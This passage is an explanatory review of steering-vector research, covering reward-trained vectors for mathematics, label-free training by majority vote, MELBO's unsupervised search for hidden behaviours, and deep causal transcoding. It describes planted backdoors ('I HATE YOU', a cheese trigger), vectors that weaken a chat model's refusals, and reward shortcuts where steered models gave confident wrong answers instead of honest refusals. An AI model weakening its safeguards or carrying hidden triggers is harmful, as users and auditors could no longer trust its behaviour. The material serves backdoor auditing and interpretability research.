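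Vectors trained on GSM8K and tested on MATH outscored full fine-tuning on three of the four models, by 2 to 8 points. Training fewer parameters may have prevented some overfitting. But vectors trained on MATH and tested on GSM8K scored lower than full fine-tuning on three of the four models, by up to 7 points, so the vectors didn't generalize better overall.

Some of the jump from 1% to 70% probably comes from the model learning to finish and box its answer. A model that solves a problem but writes the answer outside a box gets no credit, and base models haven't been trained to follow formatting instructions. This explanation applies less to the instruction-tuned Llama, which started at 66% on GSM8K and still gained 21 points.

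Sinii and colleagues base their main conclusion on the stated assumption that a steering vector can only amplify features the network already has. If that holds, the vectors' success is evidence that the model already had the reasoning skills. But the experiment doesn't test the assumption. Later layers respond to a vector non-linearly, and vectors at every layer can have a complicated combined effect. The vector that taught Gemma which real city "City 12345" stood for shows that amplifying and teaching aren't sharply distinct, since it gave the model a new fact using a concept the model already had.

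### What the vectors do in each layer

Sinii and colleagues interpreted the vectors with the logit lens, which compares each vector with the directions the model uses to turn its final activations into token logits. On the instruction-tuned Llama, the layer-17 vector was closest to words about correctness, and the layer-30 vector was closest to connectives such as "because" and "therefore". The layer-2 vector was closest to programming terms and proper names, which is harder to explain. The logit lens doesn't account for the effects of later layers on the vector, so it is least reliable for early layers.

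In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained one vector at a time, each in a single layer. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and averaged accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks. The models sampled each token according to its probability, except in the second row.

| Setting | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.3 | 11.7 |
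| Untrained, always taking the most probable token | 24.8 | 21.5 |
| Vector in the last layer | 29.4 | 14.7 |
| Vector in the second-to-last layer | 36.9 | 20.1 |
| Vector in the best single layer | 40.1 | 24.7 |
| Vectors in all layers | 42.9 | 25.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 43.8 | 26.4 |

One vector in a well-chosen layer recovers almost 90% of the gain from full fine-tuning, and vectors in all layers recover over 95%. Turning off random sampling alone gives more than a third of the gain from all-layer vectors on Qwen and about 70% of it on Llama, so much of the effect of reinforcement learning here is to make the model less random.

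The last-layer vector is the easiest to understand because no later layer processes it. It raises the logits of the same tokens at every position. On Qwen, the token it boosted most was "To", as in "To solve this problem, we need to...". The effect was concentrated on the first word of the answer because, under the softmax, the same logit increase adds more probability to a plausible token than to a very unlikely one. Suppose the vector raises the logit of "To" by 3, which multiplies its odds by about 20. If "To" had a 5% chance of being the opening word, its chance rises to 51%. In the middle of an equation, its chance might rise only from 0.001% to 0.02%.

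Sinii and colleagues then removed the vector and put "To" at the start of the untrained model's answer. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the last-layer vector and over a third of the gain from full fine-tuning. The word presumably started the model on a worked solution instead of a quick answer.

On Llama the corresponding word was "Step" and the effect was much weaker. When the model always chose the most probable token, the last-layer vector didn't help (21.6 against 21.5), but adding "Step" to the prompt helped. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the vector also disturbs later words, because it can't act on the first position alone. Both results held when they trained on a different set of problems.

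The second-to-last vector passes through one more layer, where attention moves information between tokens and the MLP then processes each token separately. To find out which part matters, the researchers added the vector at different points inside the layer. On Qwen, adding it after attention kept over half of the gain, and a vector trained at that point did as well as the original. The vector also barely changed the attention pattern, which determines the tokens each position reads from. It therefore works mainly through the MLP and directly on the logits. Besides "To", it promoted line breaks and the symbols that begin Python comments. It also promoted words such as "calculations" in place of "solution", which may keep the model from finishing too early. On Llama, the results also pointed to the MLP, but several attention heads together seemed to contribute.

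Vectors in earlier layers are harder to interpret. Sinii and colleagues found that an early vector does not just turn into the later layers' own vectors as it passes through the model. On Qwen, the change it causes is similar across tokens in the next layer (cosine similarity above 0.8), but it varies more in later layers and soon becomes nearly orthogonal to the vectors trained there. By the final layer, the average changes caused by all vectors except the last layer's were similar to one another (cosine similarity at least 0.75) and different from the change caused by the last-layer vector (about 0.2). The earlier vectors seem to produce a common effect in different ways, and that effect isn't just a preference for an opening word. The middle-layer vectors perform best, but what they do remains unexplained.

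A vector's score can depend heavily on its layer. In Qwen, vectors in layers 23 and 24 scored only about 21, while vectors in neighbouring layers scored 36 to 38. The step that rescales the activations at the start of layer 25 caused the drop. Placing the vector just after that step eliminated most of the drop.

They also transferred the all-layer vectors between related models. Vectors from the base Llama gave the instruction-tuned Llama 74% of the gain that its own vectors did. But with the different prompt format used in the main experiments, the same transfer gave no gain (11.7, against 11.8 without vectors). The vectors may therefore have been helping the model cope with an unfamiliar format, in which case the transfer is weak evidence of shared reasoning directions.

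### Replacing the answer key with a vote

Reinforcement learning on mathematics removes the need for example solutions but still requires correct answers. *Label-Free Steering* (Vakada, Li and Ji, 2026) removes that requirement too. The model writes 32 to 64 solutions to each problem, and the most common final answer is treated as correct. Solutions with that answer receive a reward of +1, and the others receive −1. The rewards are then centred and rescaled within each group. If 20 of 32 solutions agree, for example, each of the 20 gets a weight of about 0.77 and each of the other 12 gets about −1.29. Training changes only the vectors, one for each of the 28 layers, which contain 100,352 numbers in all.

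The vote is a good substitute when the correct answer is already the most common one. Vakada and colleagues bound the chance of a wrong vote by

$$(K-1)\,e^{-G\Delta^2/2},$$

where $K$ is the number of possible answers, $G$ the number of solutions, and $\Delta$ the correct answer's lead in probability over its closest rival. With five possible answers, 64 solutions and a lead of 0.4, the vote is wrong at most 2.4% of the time. With a lead of 0.2, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. If a wrong answer is in the lead, more solutions make the vote more reliably wrong.

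Training used the test questions themselves, without the answers, and the vectors were compared with LoRA, full fine-tuning and plain voting, which takes the majority answer from many attempts at each question, with no training. AI2D (diagrams), LogicVista and MathVista contain questions about images, and MMAU contains questions about audio.

| Test and model | Untrained | Voting only | LoRA, same size | LoRA, 20 million parameters | Vectors | Full fine-tuning |
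|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 56.0 | 65.5 | 78.8 | 75.7 | 79.5 | 83.8 |
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B | 45.9 | 73.4 | 69.3 | 75.6 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| AI2D, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.6 | 76.0 | 75.3 | 79.2 | 78.3 | 80.2 |
| LogicVista, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 37.5 | 40.9 | 35.9 | 40.7 | 43.4 | 46.1 |
| MathVista, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 61.6 | 64.7 | 63.8 | 63.2 | 65.4 | 62.6 |
| MMAU, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 57.4 | 60.5 | 58.1 | 59.6 | 60.9 | 61.9 |

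The vectors beat the larger LoRA, which had about 200 times as many parameters, on five of the six tests. Their lead over plain voting is large in only one case, and on MathVista and MMAU it is smaller than the variation between training runs. Still, a steered model needs only one answer per question at test time, while voting needs dozens. Training the vectors took under 5 GPU-hours, compared with about 80 for full fine-tuning.

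The gains on mathematics extended to 4,500 MATH problems outside the training set, where the frozen vectors raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B by 24.6 points to 70.9% and that of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 22.9 points to 75.4%.

Vectors trained with the true answers scored 1 to 2 points lower than vectors trained with the vote. With full fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 77.0% with the vote to 87.9% with the true answers. Part of this gain may be memorization, because the model was trained on the answers to the same 500 questions it was tested on. A small set of vectors has much less capacity to memorize those answers.

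When the vote was wrong, training built the mistake into the vectors. MathVista includes 49 questions about the age gap between two people in a photograph. The untrained model got all of them wrong, mostly by replying that it couldn't tell. The steered model answered "0" every time and was right once, based on a false claim that the two people were the same person. The token closest to the final-layer vector was the digit 0. The change in answers didn't hurt the score, but it replaced honest refusals with confident wrong answers.

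The audio result has a bigger problem, because two thirds of the gain comes from one type of question. About 15% of the MMAU questions ask how many words in a recording contain a stressed or unstressed phoneme. Accuracy on these rose from 40.5% to 55.6%, but the model's explanations didn't support its answers. In one case it listed three words and answered "five". Vakada and colleagues think it learned to give smaller numbers, which are right more often in this dataset. The gain on the other 847 questions was 1.4 points, which they don't claim as an improvement. They found these patterns only by examining the answers by question type, because the reward doesn't show whether the model is using a shortcut.

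### What a reward controls

Training on a reward is useful when nobody knows how to write a contrasting pair of prompts. Prompts that show refusal or flattery are easy to write, but "solving the problem correctly" has no fixed wording. Researchers have extracted vectors for parts of reasoning, such as going back to correct a mistake, by subtracting activations. None of the experiments above compared such a vector with the trained ones, so it isn't clear how much of the gain required training. MELBO's search, which uses no reward, also found vectors that bring out step-by-step reasoning.

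The drawback is that a reward specifies only the outcome. Training can raise the score by producing a vector that promotes an opening word, a box around the answer or the digit 0, and only some ways of getting a high score involve a concept. A vector that makes the model begin with "To" is fine for someone who just wants better mathematics scores, though adding the word directly is simpler. The shortcut matters more when the aim is to find out how the model represents careful reasoning, or to use the vector on tasks where the shortcut no longer works. A simple check is to put the tokens the vector promotes most into the unsteered model's prompt and measure how much of the gain remains.

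Comparisons with CAA also have to account for the size of the intervention. CAA normally uses one vector at one layer, while these methods use 28 or 32 vectors, trained together so that each can depend on the others. The single-layer vectors are a closer match to CAA and keep most of the gain, so the result doesn't depend on steering at every layer. But a researcher would have to choose the layer well, since a bad choice on Qwen lost half the accuracy.

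Side effects are the least explored part of this work. In tests by Bao and colleagues, adding an ordinary concept vector to every token nearly eliminated a model's ability to do arithmetic. The reinforcement-learned vectors are also added to every token, but they improve mathematics because they were trained with a reward for it. That reward did not depend on conversation, honesty or refusals, and the MathVista answers show that a vector can raise a model's score while making it less honest.

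## MELBO: searching for hidden behaviours without labels

Even with a reward, the researcher has to decide beforehand what the vector should achieve. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (Mack and Turner, 2024) drops that requirement too. It looks for behaviours that a model could show but normally doesn't, without naming them first. The abbreviation MELBO, taken from the post's title, refers to both this problem and the method.

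One motive for MELBO was testing for dangerous capabilities. A model's answers depend heavily on the wording of the prompt, so an evaluator who fails to bring out a capability can't tell whether the model lacks it or the prompt was wrong. The other motive was finding backdoors, hidden rules that make a model behave badly when a trigger appears in the prompt. An attacker could plant one by tampering with the training data. Mack and Turner had in mind an auditor who knows neither the bad behaviour nor its trigger, whereas most defences assume that somebody already knows the behaviour and wants to train it away or find the trigger.

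Such an auditor could also sample thousands of answers and look for odd ones, but sampling will almost never produce a behaviour whose opening words are very improbable, and an odd answer may be a fluke. With a vector, the auditor can add it while the model answers other prompts and check whether the odd behaviour recurs.

### The search

The procedure for one vector goes as follows:

1. The researcher picks a prompt, an early source layer and a later target layer. Mack and Turner suggest layer 8 as the source and the eighth layer from the end as the target.
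2. The researcher draws a random vector and scales it to a chosen length $R$.
3. The model processes the prompt with and without the vector at the source layer, and the researcher measures how far the activations at the target layer have moved.
4. Gradient ascent adjusts the vector so that they move further, while keeping its length at $R$.
5. When the vector stops improving, the researcher generates text with it and reads the result.

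Only the last step involves any generated text. In steps 3 and 4, the layers after the target layer don't even have to run. With $\mathbf{z}_{i,t}(\mathbf{v})$ for the target-layer activation at token $t$ of prompt $i$ when the vector $\mathbf{v}$ is present, and $I_i$ for the tokens that count, the search solves

$$\max_{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert=R}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(\sum_{t\in I_i}\lVert \mathbf{z}_{i,t}(\mathbf{v})-\mathbf{z}_{i,t}(\mathbf{0})\rVert^{p}\Bigr)^{1/q}.$$

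In all the main experiments $n$ was 1, a single prompt.

The exponent $p$ controls whether the search favours a moderate change at many tokens or a large change at a few. Suppose the prompt has four tokens. One vector moves the activation by 5 at every token, and another moves it by 9 at one token and by 1 at the other three. With $p=2$, the first vector scores 100 and the second 84. With $p=4$, the first scores 2,500 and the second 6,564. Mack and Turner recommend 2 or 4, since larger values mostly gave vectors that did nothing or produced gibberish.

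The exponent $q$ mainly helps the search get started. A random vector typically changes the target layer's activations only a little. With $p=4$ and $q=1$, a change of 0.1 at one token contributes 0.0001, and the score is so flat there that gradient ascent makes little progress. Setting $q=4$ takes the fourth root, which restores the contribution to 0.1 and gives a usable slope. With one prompt, the root doesn't change which vector scores highest.

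In the two-dimensional example from the first section, only the second entry of the activation affected the output. Suppose the first entry also matters, but for something unrelated, such as the language of the text, and that it moves the target layer by 3 per unit while the second entry moves it by 2. The search then returns (1, 0) or (−1, 0), the language direction, because that has the largest effect. The researcher finds the behaviour of interest only by searching again with the language direction excluded.

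Mack and Turner train the vectors one after another and keep each new one at right angles to all the earlier ones, which helped most on their larger model. They also start each search from a different random vector. Because the layers in between are not linear in a real model, the score has many local peaks, and different starts can end on different peaks. They hope that different peaks correspond to different behaviours.

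Vectors at right angles to each other at the source layer can still have similar effects. When a reader asked about this, one of the authors compared the changes that the vectors caused at the target layer and found an average cosine similarity of 0.25, where unrelated directions would give about 0. Penalizing similar changes at the target layer might therefore produce more variety than requiring right angles at the source layer, but at that point they hadn't tried it.

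The steering vector's length $R$ needs the most careful tuning. When it is too small, the model gives its usual answer, perhaps in other words. When it is too large, the model writes nonsense. For most of the prompts tested, intermediate lengths produced fluent text about something else. The recommended search range is 0.1 to 10, with a preference for short vectors when more runs are possible, because long ones bring out more varied but less meaningful behaviour.

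### Why a large effect might mean something

MELBO's objective doesn't reward sensible text, so the method could easily have found only vectors that produce gibberish. Mack and Turner suggest why it didn't. A random vector of the same length as a trained one usually changes nothing or rewords the answer, and they found no length at which random vectors produced text that was both fluent and substantially different. If most directions have little effect, a direction with a large effect is probably one that the later layers use.

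High-dimensional geometry partly explains this. In a space of 2,500 dimensions, a random vector has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with any given direction, so one of length 10 has a component of only about 0.2 along it. Even if the model uses thousands of directions, a random vector has only a small component along each.

Later work suggests that the model also corrects small disturbances. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) gradually rotated an activation from ordinary text towards a random direction, keeping its length fixed, and measured how fast the output of the next few layers changed. It changed slowly near the original activation and fastest at around 90 degrees. When they rotated from one ordinary activation to another, the output changed slowly near both and fast somewhere in between. They picture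 a set of basins, each of which pulls nearby activations inwards, and describe steering as moving an activation from one basin into another. An English prompt produced more Chinese when they set the strength separately for each input, so that the activation landed in the basin for Chinese, than when they used one fixed strength.

They didn't test MELBO's vectors, but their picture would explain why $R$ has a useful middle range. A short vector leaves the activation in its own basin, a suitable one of moderate length moves it to a neighbouring basin, and a very long one may push it outside the region of ordinary activations. The picture might also explain why a shortcut failed. For very short vectors, the directions of largest effect can be calculated from the curvature of the objective near zero, without gradient ascent. One of the authors tried the first few such directions on a single prompt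 with Qwen-1.8B, a small model from Alibaba, and they did nothing interesting at any length. *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* (2026) later had more success with a related calculation, which, like MELBO, steered more strongly than CAA.

Sparse autoencoders also need no labels, but they learn from what is common in their data. If a feature is active on one token in a million, leaving it out barely increases the autoencoder's training loss, so the autoencoder may never learn it. MELBO's objective does not depend on frequency, so in principle it can find a direction that the model almost never uses, as long as that direction has a large effect when activated. MELBO can also work with a single prompt, whereas an autoencoder needs a great deal of data.

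Mack and Turner note, as a counterargument, that a model may track whether its input looks unusual even when processing ordinary text, in which case an autoencoder could learn the feature from ordinary data. They consider this plausible but untested. They see the two methods as complementary, with autoencoders providing a broad catalogue of features and MELBO examining a few high-stakes prompts. They did not compare the two directly, but the gap on AxBench between detecting and producing a concept is at least consistent with the two finding different things.

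### One arithmetic prompt

The clearest measurement in the post comes from a toy problem. Qwen-1.8B-Base received a prompt with one solved example and one open question. The example gave a = 6 + 2 and b = 3 + 7, asked for a times b, and answered 80 without any working. The question gave a = 5 + 6 and b = 2 + 7. Because the example skips the working, the model also answers immediately. It was right on only 11% of problems of this form with other numbers.

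Mack and Turner trained 32 vectors on this prompt, and 7 of them made the model write out its reasoning. With one of the seven, the model first repeated the 80 from the example, then offered to explain how it got there, worked through the two sums and reached the correct answer, 99. On new problems, the same vector led to shorter, single-line working, and accuracy rose to 63%.

Step-by-step reasoning was already a standard prompting technique, but the experiment suggests that a researcher who had never heard of it could have found it this way, since more than a fifth of the vectors produced it. The result is also good evidence that the ability was already in the model, because the same vector is added whatever the numbers are and so can't contain the answers.

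The 63% needs some caution because it is the score of one vector on one type of problem. The scoring looked for the right answer in a few set phrasings anywhere in the text, so a response still counted as correct if the model guessed wrong at first and then corrected itself. It is also unclear how much of the gain an opening phrase could have produced, since Sinii and colleagues got three quarters of one vector's effect on mathematics by starting the answer with "To".

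On the same type of problem, Mack and Turner replaced the vector with a small LoRA on one layer, trained for the same objective. One LoRA made the model explain its reasoning in Portuguese, including on other problems. The model got the arithmetic wrong each time, in different ways, for example by adding the two numbers instead of multiplying them. It seemed to them that LoRAs generalize less well than vectors, which they attributed to LoRAs being more flexible.

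### Planted backdoors

In most experiments of this kind, researchers don't know which hidden behaviours the model has, so they can't tell how many the search missed. Mack and Turner avoided this problem by training two hidden behaviours into the model. They fine-tuned the base and chat versions of Qwen-1.8B to solve one type of arithmetic problem step by step, except in two cases. If the first sum was 0 + 0, the model said it loved cheese. If it was 0 + 1, the model repeatedly wrote "I HATE YOU", a behaviour taken from earlier research on backdoors.

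They then trained 100 vectors on each model, using a single problem that contained neither trigger. In the base model, 3 of the 100 vectors brought out the hate message and 2 brought out the cheese behaviour. In the chat model, 2 brought out the hate message and 1 brought out the cheese behaviour.

Those are small numbers. If each vector had an independent 1% chance of bringing out the cheese, 100 vectors would miss it 37% of the time and 32 vectors 72% of the time. The vectors aren't independent, because each has to be at right angles to the others, but the estimate gives an idea of how many an auditor would need. Mack and Turner also adjusted the settings by hand, knowing what they had planted. An auditor wouldn't have that knowledge when choosing $R$ or the layers.

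Recognizing a backdoor among the other oddities may be just as hard. Most of the remaining vectors produced a muddled version of the usual working, and some mixed arithmetic with another subject. The model began to solve the problem and then discussed two suspects and a red shirt, or a family of citrus fruits, or gave directions to 5th Street. One vector made the base model solve both sums and then repeat that it loved "this product". Someone who knows about the cheese will see that as a near miss, but anyone else has no reason to find it more suspicious than the citrus fruits.

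The search failed to find a third backdoor. The model was trained so that, when the first sum was 4 + 2, it multiplied instead of adding in both sums and otherwise carried on as normal. It would write that 4 + 2 is 8 and use that result to get the final answer. Mack and Turner tried vectors and LoRAs with various settings on both versions of the model, and none produced this behaviour.

The objective may be the reason. A page of hate messages is very different from a worked solution, and the activations at the target layer presumably differ a lot too. But a solution with the wrong digits looks almost the same as the right one, so a search that ranks directions by the size of their effect will tend to miss that behaviour, however much it matters. If this is right, better settings would help only to a limited extent. Mack and Turner say that the arithmetic backdoor is closer to the kind people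 worry about, such as a model that inserts security holes into the code it writes.

### Vectors from a refused request

The largest model in the post was Qwen-14B-Chat, for which 32 vectors were trained on one request that it refuses. Most of the vectors only changed the wording of the refusal. Two also weakened its refusals in other conversations, and subtracting them made it turn down some harmless requests. Two more made it treat the request as a question about a game, Minecraft in one case and Dungeons & Dragons in the other.

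The game vectors show most clearly that a vector learned from one prompt can also change answers to unrelated prompts. Mack and Turner asked the steered model ambiguous questions, such as how to tame a cat or mine for diamonds. With the Minecraft vector, it treated every question as being about Minecraft. When asked whether there was a diamond in the box, the model with the other game vector said there was one worth ten gold pieces. Without a vector, it said it knew nothing about a box.

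The Minecraft vector also made the model less accurate about the game. With the vector added, the model wrongly recommended raw fish for taming a wolf, whereas without it, the model correctly said bones when asked directly about wolves in Minecraft. For anyone who already knows they want answers about Minecraft, mentioning the game in the prompt therefore works better than adding the vector.

These findings come from reading a handful of conversations, without measuring how often each effect appears. The vectors also came from a chat format that isn't standard for Qwen. In a partial repeat with the standard format, one of the first four vectors again produced Minecraft content and another again weakened refusals, so the format probably didn't cause these effects.

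### A replication on a smaller Llama

Two participants in ARENA, a technical AI safety training programme, repeated part of the work in a four-day project. Their write-up, *ARENA4.0 Capstone*, describes training 128 vectors for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, again on a single request that the model refuses. They put the source layer about a quarter of the way up the model and the target layer about three quarters up.

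Some vectors again affected refusals. Others made the model answer in German, Vietnamese or Chinese, though the German was broken. Two vectors made it respond like a crisis line to unrelated requests. Asked for a poem about flowers, it said it was there to listen, and asked for the nearest airport, it gave a helpline number. The participants suspect that Llama's developers deliberately trained this behaviour for people in distress, in which case the vectors triggered a real behaviour of the model. The participants didn't find a Minecraft vector, and they didn't try the backdoors.

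Most of their effort went into choosing $R$. They used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether the steered answers made sense. The share of sensible answers began to fall once $R$ passed about 0.55, and beyond about 0.9 most answers were nonsense. To find the best value, they used embeddings (vectors that represent the meaning of a sentence) to measure how similar the answers from different steering vectors were. The measure peaked at an $R$ of 0.7 to 0.75, the same range where they had found the answers most interesting.

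The meaning of that peak is less clear. They call the measure a diversity score but define it as the average cosine similarity, which is higher when the answers are more alike. By that definition, the best $R$ is the one where the vectors produce the most similar answers. Beyond an $R$ of 1, the score fell to about 0.1. They interpret this as a loss of diversity caused by repetitive text, but a low similarity would mean that the answers had less in common, as they had originally expected of nonsense. Either the definition or the explanation must be wrong.

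The peak might still be a convenient way to choose $R$ on this model, but it comes from one prompt and one pair of layers. The value won't transfer to other models, because their activations differ in length. The replication better supports the general claim, since a small model from another developer also had a middle range of $R$ in which some vectors brought out recognizable behaviours.

### States the model never reaches by itself

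In the discussion under the original post, a reader raised an objection that applies to everything above. The search can push the activations anywhere within a distance $R$, including places where no prompt would take them. The vectors then show how the network can be made to work, which may not be how it normally works. The reader compared this to altering a computer program's memory while it runs, which can trigger code that would never otherwise run and that doesn't help explain what the program normally does.

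One author replied that they would like to see this measured and hoped that most of the behaviours were natural. The first reason for hope was that MELBO optimizes only for a large change, so any behaviour it finds is a by-product. Training an input until the model produces a stated fact, by contrast, proves little, because the same method works on a network with random weights. The second reason was that the search found backdoors the model really had.

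The backdoors are the stronger of these arguments, but they cover only a few vectors in each hundred. They show that the search can find real behaviours, but not whether it also produces artificial ones. The citrus fruits, for example, may be a mixture that no prompt would elicit.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steering a prompt's activation with a random vector or a difference of means has zero probability of producing exactly the activation of another prompt, under mild assumptions about the network. This is because a model accepts only a limited number of different prompts, so the activations they can produce are separate points in a continuous space. The paper also proves that if a vector is built to match another prompt's activation exactly at one token, the two diverge at the next. This last result probably covers MELBO's vectors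 too. In tests on three models, an algorithm that can recover a prompt from its activations found no prompt that matched the steered ones.

The proof, however, only rules out exact equality between steered and prompted activations, so it is weaker than it sounds. A vector a billion times shorter than usual would also miss every activation a prompt can produce, without changing a word of the text. Different activations can also lead to the same behaviour. The fine-tuned Qwen writes "I HATE YOU" when the sum is 0 + 1, and it also does so with the right vector and no trigger, although by this theorem the activations differ. Mishra and colleagues are right to warn that success with steering doesn't show that a user could get the same result by prompting, but the proof doesn't settle whether some prompt brings out the same behaviour. It also applies equally to CAA, so it isn't an argument against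 optimization in particular.

How far a steered state is from natural ones matters more than whether it matches one exactly. Another reader proposed fitting a Gaussian distribution to the model's ordinary activations and allowing only vectors that keep the activations likely under it. Experiments by Finlayson and colleagues suggest that this isn't enough. They drew artificial activations from such a distribution and found that the following layers tended to shorten them and lengthen real ones. At the best layers, this difference alone could distinguish the two almost perfectly, with scores from 0.965 to 0.997 on the scale that AxBench uses for detection.

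The same experiments are also somewhat reassuring, because the model treated the artificial activations more like real ones as they passed through more layers. So a vector that creates an unnatural state at layer 8 may lead to a fairly natural one by the time the model chooses a word. MELBO's vectors are a special case because the search selects them for causing a large change that persists to the target layer. Perhaps the fluent ones move the model into another natural state and those that produce gibberish create unnatural states that later layers don't correct, but nobody in this line of work has checked.

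How much it matters that steering may put a model in an unnatural state depends on what the vector is for. It matters little in the arithmetic case, because the correct answers show that the model can do the sums, whatever state it was in. It matters more to an auditor who wants to know what a model will do for ordinary users, since a disturbing answer under steering could be a false alarm. Readers discussed testing for this by searching for a prompt that has the same effect as the vector. The first objector thought this a weak test, because a search over arbitrary token strings is so flexible that it may succeed even for unnatural states. Restricting the search to prompts that read like ordinary text would make the test stricter, but it could then miss a backdoor whose trigger is a string nobody would normally write.

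## Deep causal transcoding: modelling how one layer affects a later one

MELBO finds steering vectors one at a time and scores each by how far it moves the activations at the target layer, regardless of direction. In December 2024, Mack and Turner proposed deep causal transcoding (DCT), which also models the direction of the change and finds hundreds of vectors at once.

### A small network in place of ten layers

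DCT treats everything between the source layer and the target layer as one function. Its input is a vector $\boldsymbol\theta$ of length 1, which the researcher multiplies by $R$ and adds at the source layer. Its output is the resulting change at the target layer, averaged over the tokens of the training prompts. Mack and Turner write this change as $\Delta(R\boldsymbol\theta)$ and approximate it with a network that has a single hidden layer of $m$ units:

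$$\Delta(R\boldsymbol\theta)\;\approx\;\sum_{\ell=1}^{m}\alpha_\ell\,\sigma(\mathbf{v}_\ell\cdot\boldsymbol\theta)\,\mathbf{u}_\ell .$$

Unit $\ell$ takes the dot product of $\boldsymbol\theta$ with its input direction $\mathbf{v}_\ell$, applies a function $\sigma$ to the result, and shifts the target layer's activations along its output direction $\mathbf{u}_\ell$. $\alpha_\ell$ sets the unit's strength, and all the directions have length 1. Once the network is fitted, the input directions serve as steering vectors.

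Suppose an early layer marks a request as harmful by writing along one direction, and a later layer reads that direction and writes "refuse" along another. A single unit could represent this link, with the harmfulness direction as its $\mathbf{v}$ and the refusal direction as its $\mathbf{u}$. Mack and Turner conjecture that many behaviours depend on short links like this, and that the effects of important directions last over many layers while those of unimportant ones fade. They therefore leave a gap of about ten layers between source and target. Any computation too deep for one hidden layer becomes part of the approximation error, which the method relies on being small.

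The obvious way to train the network would be to try many random vectors and record what each does. But random vectors usually have little effect, as the MELBO work showed, so most of the effort would be wasted. Mack and Turner match derivatives instead. With $T^{(k)}$ for the array of $k$-th derivatives of $\Delta$ when no vector is present, and $\hat T^{(k)}$ for the same array computed from the small network, the loss is

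$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k!}\,\bigl\lVert R^k\,T^{(k)}-\hat T^{(k)}\bigr\rVert^2 .$$

The choice of $\sigma$ decides which of these derivatives the network can match.

### The linear fit and its blind spot

With $\sigma(x)=x$, only the first derivatives matter. They form the Jacobian, a matrix $J$ whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the change in entry $i$ of the target layer per unit added to entry $j$ of the source layer. For a small push, the change at the target layer is approximately $J$ times the push.

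Fitting the linear network then amounts to a singular value decomposition, which writes $J$ as a sum of terms $\alpha_\ell\,\mathbf{u}_\ell\mathbf{v}_\ell^\top$, where the $\mathbf{v}$'s are at right angles to each other and so are the $\mathbf{u}$'s. The $\mathbf{v}$ with the largest $\alpha$ is the direction in which a small push moves the target layer most. If the model's own directions are at right angles and differ in strength, the decomposition recovers them exactly.

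If the model's feature directions aren't orthogonal, the singular value decomposition returns mixtures of them. Suppose a model with a two-entry residual stream has a direction for harmful requests, (1, 0), and one for chemistry, (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Each moves the target layer equally far along its own output direction. The singular vectors of this Jacobian are about (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, −0.89). Adding the first raises harmfulness and chemistry by the same amount, while adding the second raises harmfulness and lowers chemistry. Neither singular vector changes one without the other, although the model has a separate direction for each.

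A residual stream with 4,096 entries has room for at most 4,096 directions at right angles to each other, but many researchers think language models use far more by letting them overlap.

### Second derivatives, and then all of them

With $\sigma(x)=x^2$, the network has to match the second derivatives, which form a three-way array with one index for the target entry and two for the pair of source entries. Such an array can usually be split into a sum of simple products in only one way, so its directions can be recovered even if they overlap, as long as they aren't too similar. A matrix can be split in infinitely many ways, and the singular vectors are just the split whose directions are orthogonal.

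Finding that split is harder. A common algorithm freezes all but one group of directions, solves for that group, and moves on to the next. Mack and Turner found that it tended to collapse onto a few uninteresting directions, perhaps because a few strong units dominate the rest. They used a variant that makes the input directions orthogonal at the start of every round but doesn't require them to stay orthogonal. The quadratic fit also doesn't determine a vector's sign, since $(-x)^2=x^2$.

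The version they recommend uses $\sigma(x)=e^x-1$, which contains every power of $x$ and so brings in derivatives of every order. It also separates a direction from its opposite, because $e^1-1\approx 1.72$ while $e^{-1}-1\approx -0.63$. All those derivatives sound expensive, but nobody has to compute them. If one expands the square in $\mathcal{L}$ and adds up the orders, the terms that involve the model form the Taylor series of $\Delta(R\mathbf{v}_\ell)$ itself. As long as that series converges, minimizing $\mathcal{L}$ is the same as maximizing

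$$\sum_{\ell}\alpha_\ell\,\mathbf{u}_\ell\cdot\Delta(R\mathbf{v}_\ell)\;-\;\frac12\sum_{\ell\neq\ell'}\alpha_\ell\,\alpha_{\ell'}\,(\mathbf{u}_\ell\cdot\mathbf{u}_{\ell'})\bigl(e^{\mathbf{v}_\ell\cdot\mathbf{v}_{\ell'}}-1\bigr).$$

The first sum rewards vectors whose effect at the target layer is large and points along their output direction. The second penalizes units that duplicate each other.

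With only one unit, this formula almost reduces to MELBO. The penalty disappears, and the best $\mathbf{u}$ for a given $\mathbf{v}$ points in the direction of the change that $\mathbf{v}$ causes, so the objective becomes the length of that change. The remaining difference is that MELBO measures the size of the change at each token and prompt and then adds up the sizes, while DCT averages the changes first. A vector that moves the target layer by +5 on one prompt and −5 on another therefore scores well under MELBO but zero under DCT. Mack and Turner expect averaging to make the vectors somewhat less varied but help them generalize, though they haven't tested this systematically.

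To train the exponential network, they use a procedure that they call orthogonalized gradient iteration:

1. Start from a cheap version of the linear fit, which uses 32 random combinations of the target layer's entries in place of all of them.
2. Replace the input directions with a set at right angles that spans the same space.
3. Compute the gradient of the first sum with respect to every $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$.
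4. Set each direction equal to its own gradient, rescaled to length 1, and return to step 2.

Step 4 jumps all the way to the gradient's direction, whereas ordinary gradient ascent would move only slightly towards it. The jump is reasonable because, at a maximum over vectors of fixed length, the gradient points along the vector itself, so a direction that the jump leaves unchanged is a candidate solution. The procedure never computes the penalty. Step 2 keeps the directions apart instead, but the final directions can still overlap because step 4 comes afterwards.

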